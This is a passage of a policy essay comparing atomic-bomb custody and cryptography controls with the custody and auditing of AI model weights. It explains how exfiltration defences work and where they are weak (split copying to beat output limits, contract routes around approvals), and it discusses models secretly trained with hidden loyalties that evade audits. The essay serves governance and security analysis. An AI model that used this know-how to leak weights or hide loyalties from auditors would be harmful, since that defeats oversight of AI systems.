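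Changes in the weapons further weakened the case for civilian custody. Civilians could lock up the nuclear part of an early bomb separately, but later designs sealed it inside. By the 1960s, warheads sat on missiles ready to launch within minutes, so a separate custodian would have caused delays that the armed forces considered dangerous. The stockpile also grew from about 13 weapons in 1947 to more than 12,000 in 1959, far more than a small civilian staff could look after.

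The armed forces could also argue that they were already under civilian control. The president commanded them, and since 1947 a civilian defence secretary had run them. The Defense Department could hold the bombs without generals having the right to use them. Peter Feaver's *Guarding the guardians* traces a shift from "assertive" control, in which civilians held the weapons themselves, to "delegative" control, in which they relied more on the armed forces to follow orders. Some assertive control returned around 1960. In the following years, the government fitted coded locks to many weapons, so that whoever held them could not fire them without the code.

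The effect of civilian custody is hard to judge. Wellerstein thinks that Truman's efforts to control the bomb helped prevent its use. This is plausible, because an officer who wanted to use a bomb had to get someone else to hand it over. But nobody used a nuclear weapon under Eisenhower either, even though he gave the armed forces most of the stockpile and authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies. Custody was one protection among several, and Truman's own reluctance may have mattered more.

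### Control over people

The 1946 Act gave the government power over scientists as well as bombs. Before people could see restricted data, the FBI had to investigate their "character, associations, and loyalty", and the commission had to decide that giving them access was safe. A physicist who lost this clearance could no longer work on nuclear weapons or give informed advice about them.

After the war Oppenheimer led the AEC's General Advisory Committee, which in October 1949 advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered work on it anyway. In November 1953 a former congressional aide, William Borden, told the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets, and Nichols, who had argued for military custody in 1948 and was now the AEC's general manager, sent him a list of charges. Most of the charges concerned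 Communist associations that the Army had known about when it cleared Oppenheimer during the war, but one concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. The AEC's lawyer could use secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyers were not allowed to see. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted 2–1 against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The commission upheld the result 4–1 on 29 June, relying instead on his character and associations. Henry Smyth, who had written the official account of the bomb project, dissented. In 2022 the energy secretary annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

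The government had a serious argument for excluding Oppenheimer. He admitted lying to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of Soviet intelligence, and any state that keeps dangerous secrets must be able to exclude people it does not trust. But if officials had only wanted to end his access, they could have stopped consulting him and let his contract lapse, since it expired the day after the commission's vote. Other scientists could also see from the hearing that opposing a weapons programme could count against them.

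The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from part of their work. A ban on foreign nationals would have badly damaged the atomic bomb project. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he ran the first nuclear reactor in December 1942.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The AEC's control of fissile material depended on being able to count it. Plutonium came from huge plants, and a guard could check whether any was missing. When the commission gave the Air Force a bomb, it had one fewer itself. But a count would not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, and a developer can hand over a copy and keep its own, as Anthropic did when it supplied the Pentagon.

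Weights are more like the information covered by the Act's secrecy rules than like plutonium, and information is much harder to control. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design in 1945, before the Act but when the project was already under strict military secrecy. Similar rules would be even harder to enforce for AI, because researchers at competing companies already know much of what a government would want to keep secret, and some of it is in published papers.

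Ownership is another large difference. The government paid for almost the whole bomb project and was its only customer, so in 1946 it could claim all fissile material without taking much from anyone. Investors have put vast sums into AI developers, which serve customers around the world, so a similar takeover would require enormous compensation and disrupt many businesses.

Private ownership also makes it easier for developers to refuse a government's terms. The Franck group could not take its work elsewhere, while Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and still earn money from other customers. But the Pentagon could turn to Anthropic's competitors, whereas the wartime government had only one bomb project.

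Dario Amodei's two objections to the Pentagon's terms are a closer parallel to the dispute over custody. His objection to autonomous weapons is technical, like Bradbury's argument about the soldiers, and could become outdated in the same way. His objection to mass surveillance is closer to Lilienthal's case for civilian custody, which did not depend on anyone's technical skill but prevailed only as long as the president agreed with it.

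## US government attempts to control cryptography research

Congress made atomic information secret by default in 1946, but it never passed such a law for cryptography, the making and breaking of codes. For decades it hardly needed one, because nearly everyone doing serious work in the field worked for the government. In the 1970s academics and companies took up the subject, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, tried to control research it had not commissioned. Over the next 25 years the government largely failed in its attempts at control, which used patent law, research grants, export licences and a chip of its own design.

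### The letter and the secrecy orders

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In a public-key system each person has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key that decrypts it. Strangers can therefore communicate securely. The NSA regarded the technique as classified, but Diffie and Hellman had worked it out without access to secret material.

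In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a symposium with several papers on cryptography. He warned that presenting them could expose the institute and the authors to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. Meyer gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA, as Wallerstein (1982) recounts in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied trying to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. The symposium went ahead and the government took no action, though some graduate students had let their faculty advisers present their papers so that they would have their universities' legal backing.

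The secrecy orders of 1978 carried criminal penalties. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and in October 1977 the university applied for a patent through an affiliated foundation. Six months later the Patent Office told him that he could face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. The office gave no reason, end date or way to appeal.

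Carl Nicolai and three partners received a secrecy order for their "phasorphone", a voice scrambler for telephones and CB radios. It cost about $100, far less than its competitors. According to Time, the NSA offered the inventors research contracts and then asked them to become consultants, and they refused both times.

The NSA was divided over whether to classify Nicolai's device, according to the agency's own account, which is quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). Two directorates, including the one that protected American communications, saw no reason to classify it. One official, Howard Rosenblum, wrote that so many similar systems were already public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The operations directorate, whose job was interception, disagreed.

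After protests and press coverage, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's in October. No court was involved, and the university's patent counsel had not used the formal procedure for challenging an order. *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (1978) credits other steps taken by the university's administration.

### How the Invention Secrecy Act works

The Patent Office issued both orders under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which is still in force. The office screens every application and sends sensitive ones to a defence agency, such as the Army, the Energy Department or the NSA. If the agency's head believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order. The list of sensitive subjects is classified. The latest public version, from 1971, includes inflatable boats (Nestor 2026, *Dubiously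 Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*).

While an order lasts, the inventor may not publish the invention, describe it to investors or customers who do not already know about it, or apply for a patent abroad without permission. The Patent Office will not grant a patent, even if the invention qualifies for one. An order expires after a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. An inventor may petition to disclose the invention or end the order, but the Patent Office sends such petitions to a defence agency to decide, according to the USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025). If the agency refuses to lift the order, the inventor can appeal to the commerce secretary.

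Under the Act, inventors can also claim compensation for losses caused by the order and for government use of the invention. If the two sides cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. Proving a loss is hard because the inventor has not been allowed to find customers. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* describes *Constant v. United States*, in which an inventor won the right to claim for lost financing and licences but got nothing after trial because his evidence was too speculative.

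Few inventors seek compensation for secrecy orders. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) counted 29 claims against the Defense Department since 1945, although the main military patent board had requested more than 41,000 secrecy orders. The committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real". It also found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate.

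*Invention Secrecy Activity*, Aftergood's compilation of Patent Office figures, lists 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024, the latest year it covers. The office issued 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before. None of the 356 applied to private inventors, who had received 25 in fiscal 2023. In *Your patent sucks*, the patent attorney Hansen (2026) reports 6,543 orders in force and 18 new ones on private inventors in fiscal 2025, but he does not name his source. The NSA requested only two new orders in the five years to 2024, so it hardly relies on this power now.

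The Act has a gap, because the Patent Office reviews only inventions for which someone seeks a patent. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised RSA, the first widely used public-key system. *Scientific American* described it in August 1977, four months before MIT applied for a patent, so a secrecy order would have come too late to keep it secret.

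### Grants and voluntary review

The NSA also tried to influence research through funding. In 1977 it asked the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of American basic research, to coordinate policy on cryptography. An NSF official agreed to let the NSA review grant proposals but said the foundation would not accept an objection without reasons. In 1980 Inman warned the NSF that publishing the results of proposed work by Adleman and Rivest could seriously harm national security. The NSA suggested that the two men discuss support with the agency directly.

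The NSF funded both Rivest and Adleman. Adleman's grant required him to report any results that might need classification and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to this wording and negotiated a different version. It pointed out that it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it circulated them to other experts for comment.

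In 1980 the American Council on Education, a body representing universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. They considered compulsory review of all cryptography papers but rejected it, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. In 1981 they recommended a trial of voluntary review.

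Under this system, authors could send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly with any requested changes and, as far as possible, its reasons. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals did not have to follow the result.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found a problem with two. Wallerstein reports that everyone was satisfied with the outcome in both cases. This is a good record, but it covers only authors who chose to take part. Davida, the only member of the study group to dissent, feared that voluntary review would be a first step towards compulsory review. The NSA worried instead that a "blockbuster" paper might reach a journal before the agency's reviewers could react.

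### The case for secrecy

The NSA had good reasons to worry about the publication of cryptography research. It could give foreign governments codes the NSA could not break, or show them that their existing codes were weak. It could also expose American codes, which were slow to replace. In 1982 some equipment in use dated from soon after the Second World War, and the agency was designing systems to last until 2030. The agency also could not explain every objection without revealing things outsiders did not know.

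One episode supports the NSA's case for secrecy. In the 1970s IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher for government and commercial use, with the NSA's involvement. IBM's designers knew of a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened the cipher against it and, at the NSA's request, kept the attack secret. Academics did not publish it until about 1990, so the secrecy probably protected a useful technique for more than a decade.

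But only IBM and the NSA knew that secret, and most of the work the agency worried about was already spreading through universities. Secrecy also had drawbacks for American security. Researchers saw that private companies would also need encryption as dependence on computers grew (Corrigan-Gibbs, *Keeping Secrets*, 2014). In a 1982 review, the National Academy of Sciences concluded that "security through secrecy" would discourage research and eventually weaken the country's technology (National Academies, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, 1996).

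### Export licences and the Clipper chip

In the early 1990s the State Department still controlled most encryption as a munition, so a company needed a licence to sell it abroad. From 1992 a company could easily get one for mass-market software only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys an attacker must try. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 computers. A 56-bit key would have taken the same machines about 26 years.

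American software companies therefore had to sell products with weak encryption abroad or maintain separate domestic and export versions. *Export control* describes the result as a struggle between businesses that needed cryptography for electronic commerce and officials who feared losing their ability to eavesdrop.

In April 1993, the Clinton administration announced its answer, the Clipper chip. It would give telephone users much stronger encryption than 40 bits, but the government would hold a copy of every chip's key. An agency in the Commerce Department and another in the Treasury would each store half of the key. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing the key for that conversation, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could get both halves from the agencies, decrypt the block and listen. Officials reasonably wanted to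 preserve a power that courts already let police use.

Clipper was voluntary, and few people wanted it. The NSA had designed the cipher and kept it secret, so buyers could not check it, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys the US government held. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way for callers to use Clipper's strong encryption without letting the police unlock it. The chip used a 16-bit checksum to test the block of data that the police needed to decrypt a call. The checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try random blocks until a false one passed. The government abandoned Clipper within a few years.

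### Bernstein and Junger

Meanwhile, two academics challenged the export rules under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 because he needed a licence to publish its source code. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in his favour, holding that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking). In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed 2–1.

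The Ninth Circuit withdrew that appeal ruling in September 1999 and decided to hear the case again with more judges, so the ruling is not a precedent. The government relaxed its rules before the hearing, and the case went back to Patel, who dismissed it in 2003 because Bernstein no longer faced a concrete threat. Other judges may still find her earlier rulings persuasive, but they do not have to follow them.

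Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for his course. He lost in the district court in 1998 but won an appeal in the Sixth Circuit on 4 April 2000. The appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Its ruling is still binding in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. The court did not strike down the export rules, and it accepted that the government may restrict code because of what it does, if the restriction serves an important interest and goes no further than necessary. It sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new export rules. The Supreme Court has never settled whether the First Amendment protects source code.

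### Why control failed, and whether it would fail for AI

In January 2000 the government let companies export most mass-market encryption after a single review, and let anyone post open source code online if they notified officials. The threat of losing in court may have contributed to this change, but commercial pressure probably mattered more. Software companies were losing foreign sales, and more than half of the House had sponsored a bill to loosen the controls.

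The controls were also failing by then. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, which soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. MIT Press printed the source code as a book, and the export rules did not stop people from taking it overseas. Foreigners could also write their own encryption software. OpenSSL, which came to protect much of the web, grew out of an Australian program. In October 2000 the US government chose a Belgian cipher to replace DES.

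Frontier AI models are easier to control than cryptography, mainly because few organisations can train them. Anyone with an ordinary computer and some skill could turn a paper on public-key cryptography into a working program. A paper on AI training is far less useful without thousands of specialised chips, and the leading companies no longer publish many of their methods. A government can therefore restrict new models by regulating only a handful of developers and their suppliers. It can also stop a model that customers use over the internet, as the US government did with one letter in June 2026. However, once a developer publishes a model's weights, a government cannot realistically recall them, just as it could not recall PGP.

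Foreign supply also limits American control of AI, but less than it limited control of encryption. A Belgian cipher could be as good as an American one, whereas a foreign AI model may be good enough for most customers and still be well behind the best. Commercial demand for AI is at least as strong as it was for encryption, but it may protect a developer's sales without protecting its independence. Clipper failed because customers did not want the government to have a key, but many businesses would probably accept a government review of an AI model if they could use the model afterwards.

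The courts are the least certain protection. Junger won because programmers read source code to learn from it, but nobody can read a model's weights this way. A court might still protect the weights as information, or protect the developer's choices about how the model answers. Someone also has to sue, and an AI developer may need the cooperation of the officials it sues for its next release. Bernstein and Junger didn't have this problem because they had no products awaiting government approval.

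Voluntary review might transfer to AI better than compulsory licensing. Wallerstein thought it suited cryptography because the field had only a few dozen researchers, produced fewer than 100 papers a year and rarely caused problems, and because the NSA understood the work. AI research is far too large for this, but only a few companies release frontier models, and only a few times a year. The government would still need reviewers as competent as the NSA's, and developers would need to be free to refuse, just as cryptographers could ignore the NSA's advice and publish anyway.

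## Custody of model weights and outside audit

A frontier model's weights are easier to guard than a cryptography paper because they take up terabytes and most people who work with a model need only its answers, not a copy of the file. A developer can therefore keep the weights on a few machines and decide in advance who may move them. Outside auditors can then check whether the developer has followed its own rules. These safeguards do not depend on who sits on the board, although directors can weaken them.

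### The five security levels

The main reference on custody is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, a nonprofit research organisation. RAND interviewed 32 experts for it, 14 of them from frontier AI companies. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribing staff, and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

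| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Encryption where practical, access controls, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, logs of sensitive actions, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal employees | Approval by several people, interfaces that resist copying, two independent layers of security |
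| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on output, hardware-protected logs, vetting of investors, four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. Some of the necessary technology might take five years to develop, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced states.

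Outsiders can't easily tell which level a developer has reached. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that most frontier developers are finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps adopting some SL4 measures, but stresses that this is "not publicly stated anywhere". SL2 does not cover insiders, so if the estimate is right, many developers have only recently begun to protect themselves properly against their own employees. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a post by multipliercg, describes the SL5 Task Force, which is trying to turn the highest level into a standard companies could adopt. The post also says that laboratories' security teams want better protection but are trying not to slow development.

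### How the main measures work

With multi-person approval, a computer carries out a sensitive command only after two or more named people have approved it, each with their own login. The computer has to enforce this because a junior employee may find it hard to insist on a written policy when a senior manager is in a hurry. RAND therefore wants developers at SL3 to enforce their security rules through code.

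Most staff would also work with the weights only through an interface that makes copying difficult. A researcher could question the model or run an experiment and get the results, but could not download the weights.

Hardware can also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the equipment lets out one megabyte per second. That is enough for more than 150,000 English words a second, but copying the whole model would take 23 days. If ten groups of machines each held a copy, a thief could take a different tenth from each and finish in a little over two days. This is one reason to keep few copies, as RAND recommends. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were very useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would severely harm that work without stopping thieves.

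A tamper-evident log makes it hard to hide the copying of model weights. Each entry contains a short digital fingerprint calculated from that entry and the one before it. If an administrator edits an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so someone outside the company's management should regularly receive the latest one. RAND would also protect the logs with hardware at SL4.

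With split custody, a cloud company stores the encrypted weights, and it and the developer each hold part of the key, much as two agencies would have done with the Clipper chip. Neither company can then decrypt the stored file alone. But a computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, and whoever operates the computer might then be able to read the weights. Confidential computing addresses this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the processor. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this technology, although it was not ready for commercial use in mid-2024.

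Splitting the key also gives the cloud company a veto over moving the weights. That may be useful if the company is neutral, but Amazon and Google both provide cloud computing to Anthropic and own large stakes in it. A developer that wanted an independent check could give part of the key to a trustee or a specialist firm instead.

### Following a request for a copy

Suppose a developer has adopted all the measures above, and its chief executive tells an engineer to send the company's newest weights to an investment firm run by the chief executive's friend.

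The engineer's interface does not let her download the file, so to send it she has to submit an export request naming the recipient and the purpose, which creates a permanent log entry. If she refuses, the executive has to find someone else to submit it.

The request then goes to three approvers: the head of security, a senior researcher and a member of the board's safety committee. The head of security refuses because the investment firm has no contract and no secure place to store the weights. The executive could dismiss him and appoint someone more cooperative, so the rule works only if the executive cannot change the list of approvers alone. RAND's SL4 measures include a security team with authority to put security ahead of other managers' wishes, but a company still has to protect that team from dismissal.

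If all three approve, the cloud company must release its part of the key. It probably knows too little to judge whether the transfer is wise, but it can check that the request carries the three signatures. The copy then takes 23 days to leave unless technicians lift the hardware limit or carry the drives out of the building, either of which would require further approval. Meanwhile, the safety committee can see the transfer in the log and stop it.

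The executive would do better to use a legitimate route, such as a contract that makes the investment firm a customer with the right to run the model on its own servers. RAND treats this as a normal way to deploy a model, and the Pentagon has already run Claude on systems that Anthropic could not reach. The approvers would see a valid contract and might have no grounds to refuse. Closing this gap would require board approval for any contract that puts weights outside the company's control. Custody rules can force an executive to involve other people, but someone with authority over him still has to decide whether the transfer is acceptable.

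### What custody rules cannot do

No custody rule can block a valid legal order. Under such an order, the approvers would have to approve the transfer, and the cloud company would have to release its part of the key. Whether the Defense Production Act (DPA) could compel a developer to surrender weights is unsettled, but a clear statute could. RAND mostly assumes a foreign state is trying to take the weights in secret. It warns that companies will find weights much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services use state power against targets on their own soil.

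A developer could keep part of the key abroad so that it could not comply with an order to hand over the weights. But a court might punish the developer, and the foreign government would gain a veto. Custody rules are more useful for sending an order through lawyers and several managers, who can question whether it is valid and ask a judge to suspend it. They also leave a record of how many copies the government received. The civilian commission that held America's first atomic bombs had no stronger protection, because the president could order it to hand them over.

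Custody of the weights also does little to stop a takeover that does not require copying them. RAND points out that a model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, so a rival that hires the research team gets much of what it needs. An executive can also use a powerful model for his own purposes inside the company, where he already has access.

Tighter security could make that kind of misuse easier. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most. That would leave fewer people who could steal them, but also fewer who might notice their superiors doing something wrong. One danger in the argument about AI-enabled coups is that a small group could have exclusive access to the best AI. Companies can reduce this risk by letting more people see the logs than can access the weights.

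### Who audits the developers

An auditor could check whether these rules exist and whether anyone follows them. By late 2026, US developers faced two state laws on audits and had made two sets of voluntary promises.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor may inspect | Who sees the result | Standing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Everything reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | The public and state officials, with redactions | Audits compulsory from 2028 |
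| California AB 1405 | The client, from a state register | Depends on the audit | The client | Register due by 2029 |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on each developer's terms | Depends on each developer's terms | Depends on each developer's terms | Voluntary pledges |
| White House accord | The developer | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work | A committee of the developer's board | Voluntary |

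#### Illinois

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit rule in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. From 2028 they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor every year to check that they comply with the Act's safety and disclosure rules.

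The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may keep them on its premises and forbid note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact it to protect trade secrets or security.

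The Act is unusually relevant to custody because it requires developers to explain in their frameworks how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". RAND deals with theft and copying but not tampering. Under the Act, however, if the executive in the example got all the approvals the framework required, the transfer would be authorised. The auditor could criticise weak approval rules, but the Act does not say how many people must approve a transfer or who they should be.

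The Act's incident-reporting rule is also narrow. Developers must report unauthorised access to weights, or theft of them, as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A developer that discovered a stolen copy before anyone had used it would therefore not have to report the theft under that rule.

The penalties are small for such large companies. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A first penalty is at most 0.2% of the revenue threshold for the audit rule. A bad published report might worry customers and investors more than a penalty would.

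#### California

California enacted a law regulating AI auditors in September, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the legislature's digest of it. By 2029 the state must create a public register of AI auditors, after which only registered auditors may sell the kinds of audit the law covers. People can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which can investigate and remove the auditor from the register. The registration requirement does not itself oblige developers to commission audits, and the auditor's report goes to the client.

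Legislators weakened the auditor independence rules as they revised the bill. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, but the final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit. An auditor who hopes for a well-paid job at a laboratory therefore has a reason to be lenient, though the law also forbids audits by anyone whose interests or relationships would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

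A companion law, SB 813, takes effect on 1 January. Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes it as a voluntary framework for organisations that assess AI models, with requirements for their expertise, methods and independence.

#### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on developers to pace their work on new models, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The news agency ANI reported that Amodei's first step was to embed outside evaluators in the labs. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

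Evaluators who work inside a laboratory could learn much more than an auditor who visits once a year. They might watch a model's training, talk to the engineers and notice when a rule changes. But a company that invites evaluators can restrict their access or ask them to leave, and people who spend months with a team may come to share its outlook. Evaluators would be more independent if someone outside the company appointed them and they could report concerns outside it.

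#### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes four layers of protection in the one-page document. Each company should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both the team and the auditor.

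The committee is a strength because an auditor who reports to independent directors is harder for management to ignore. But the accord is voluntary and says only that it may make sense "over time" to write the commitments into law. Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Still, companies could start these audits at once, while Illinois will not require any until 2028. Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent evaluation.

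Trump had said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

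The Force's announced tasks are to coordinate federal policy, consult companies and the public, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Crowell & Moring mention no power to inspect a company or punish it for breaking the accord. The Force's leaders also have other dealings with the signatories. Michael wrote the Pentagon's memorandum calling Anthropic a security risk, which makes him a poor choice as a neutral judge of whether Anthropic has kept its promises, though he may know the industry well.

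### Whether an audit would notice a takeover

Illinois comes closest to tracking changes of control, through a separate disclosure rule that starts in January 2027. A large developer must file a statement of its owners with the state every year, and again whenever ownership of a frontier model changes or the filed information changes materially. A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5% or has done so in the previous five years. A listed company only has to name owners of 50% or more.

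OpenAI would therefore have to list the OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft, which each owned roughly a quarter of it in October 2025. Once OpenAI went public, neither would reach the 50% threshold, although securities law also requires large shareholders of listed companies to identify themselves. A list of owners may also fail to show who controls the company, because the Foundation's power over OpenAI's board comes from its Class N stock.

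The disclosure rule would probably miss a licence-and-hire deal too, because a deal like Microsoft's with Inflection doesn't change who owns the company or the model. An auditor might notice that the safety team had left, but possibly not until the next annual audit.

A model that someone had altered to serve one party would be even harder to detect. Hindustan Times reports that auditors under the accord would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. If a developer's leaders had secretly trained a model to be loyal to them, it would be working as they intended, so the auditor would have to compare the model with what the company had told its customers and the public.

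The Illinois Act could cover some of these cases. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that escapes its developer's or user's control, so a hidden loyalty that turned a model against its user might count. But the harm would have to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A model that quietly helped one faction win a political struggle might cause neither. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would not apply to a model that officials lawfully ordered a developer to alter for their own use.

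A model with a hidden loyalty might pass its tests. Auditors would have a better chance of finding the loyalty if they could examine the training data and the record of every change to the weights, as well as question the finished model. They could also take a digital fingerprint of the weights they tested and compare it with the fingerprint of the copy that customers use. A match would show that nobody had swapped or altered the model since the test, but it would not rule out a hidden loyalty that the test had missed.

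Employees may notice such things before auditors do. Illinois protects staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the Act to state or federal officials. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with directors every quarter, but not with any director or officer a report accuses. But the engineer in the example might not be covered, and would then have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

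An audit could look for takeovers directly. RAND suggests that security testers try to extract the weights, and an auditor could similarly submit a fake request for a copy and see who approves it. The auditor could also ask for every contract that gives an outsider a veto, a copy of the weights or a right to hire staff, and check who can replace the people who approve transfers. The independent directors and a state official should receive the full report at the same time as management, since it may concern the chief executive.
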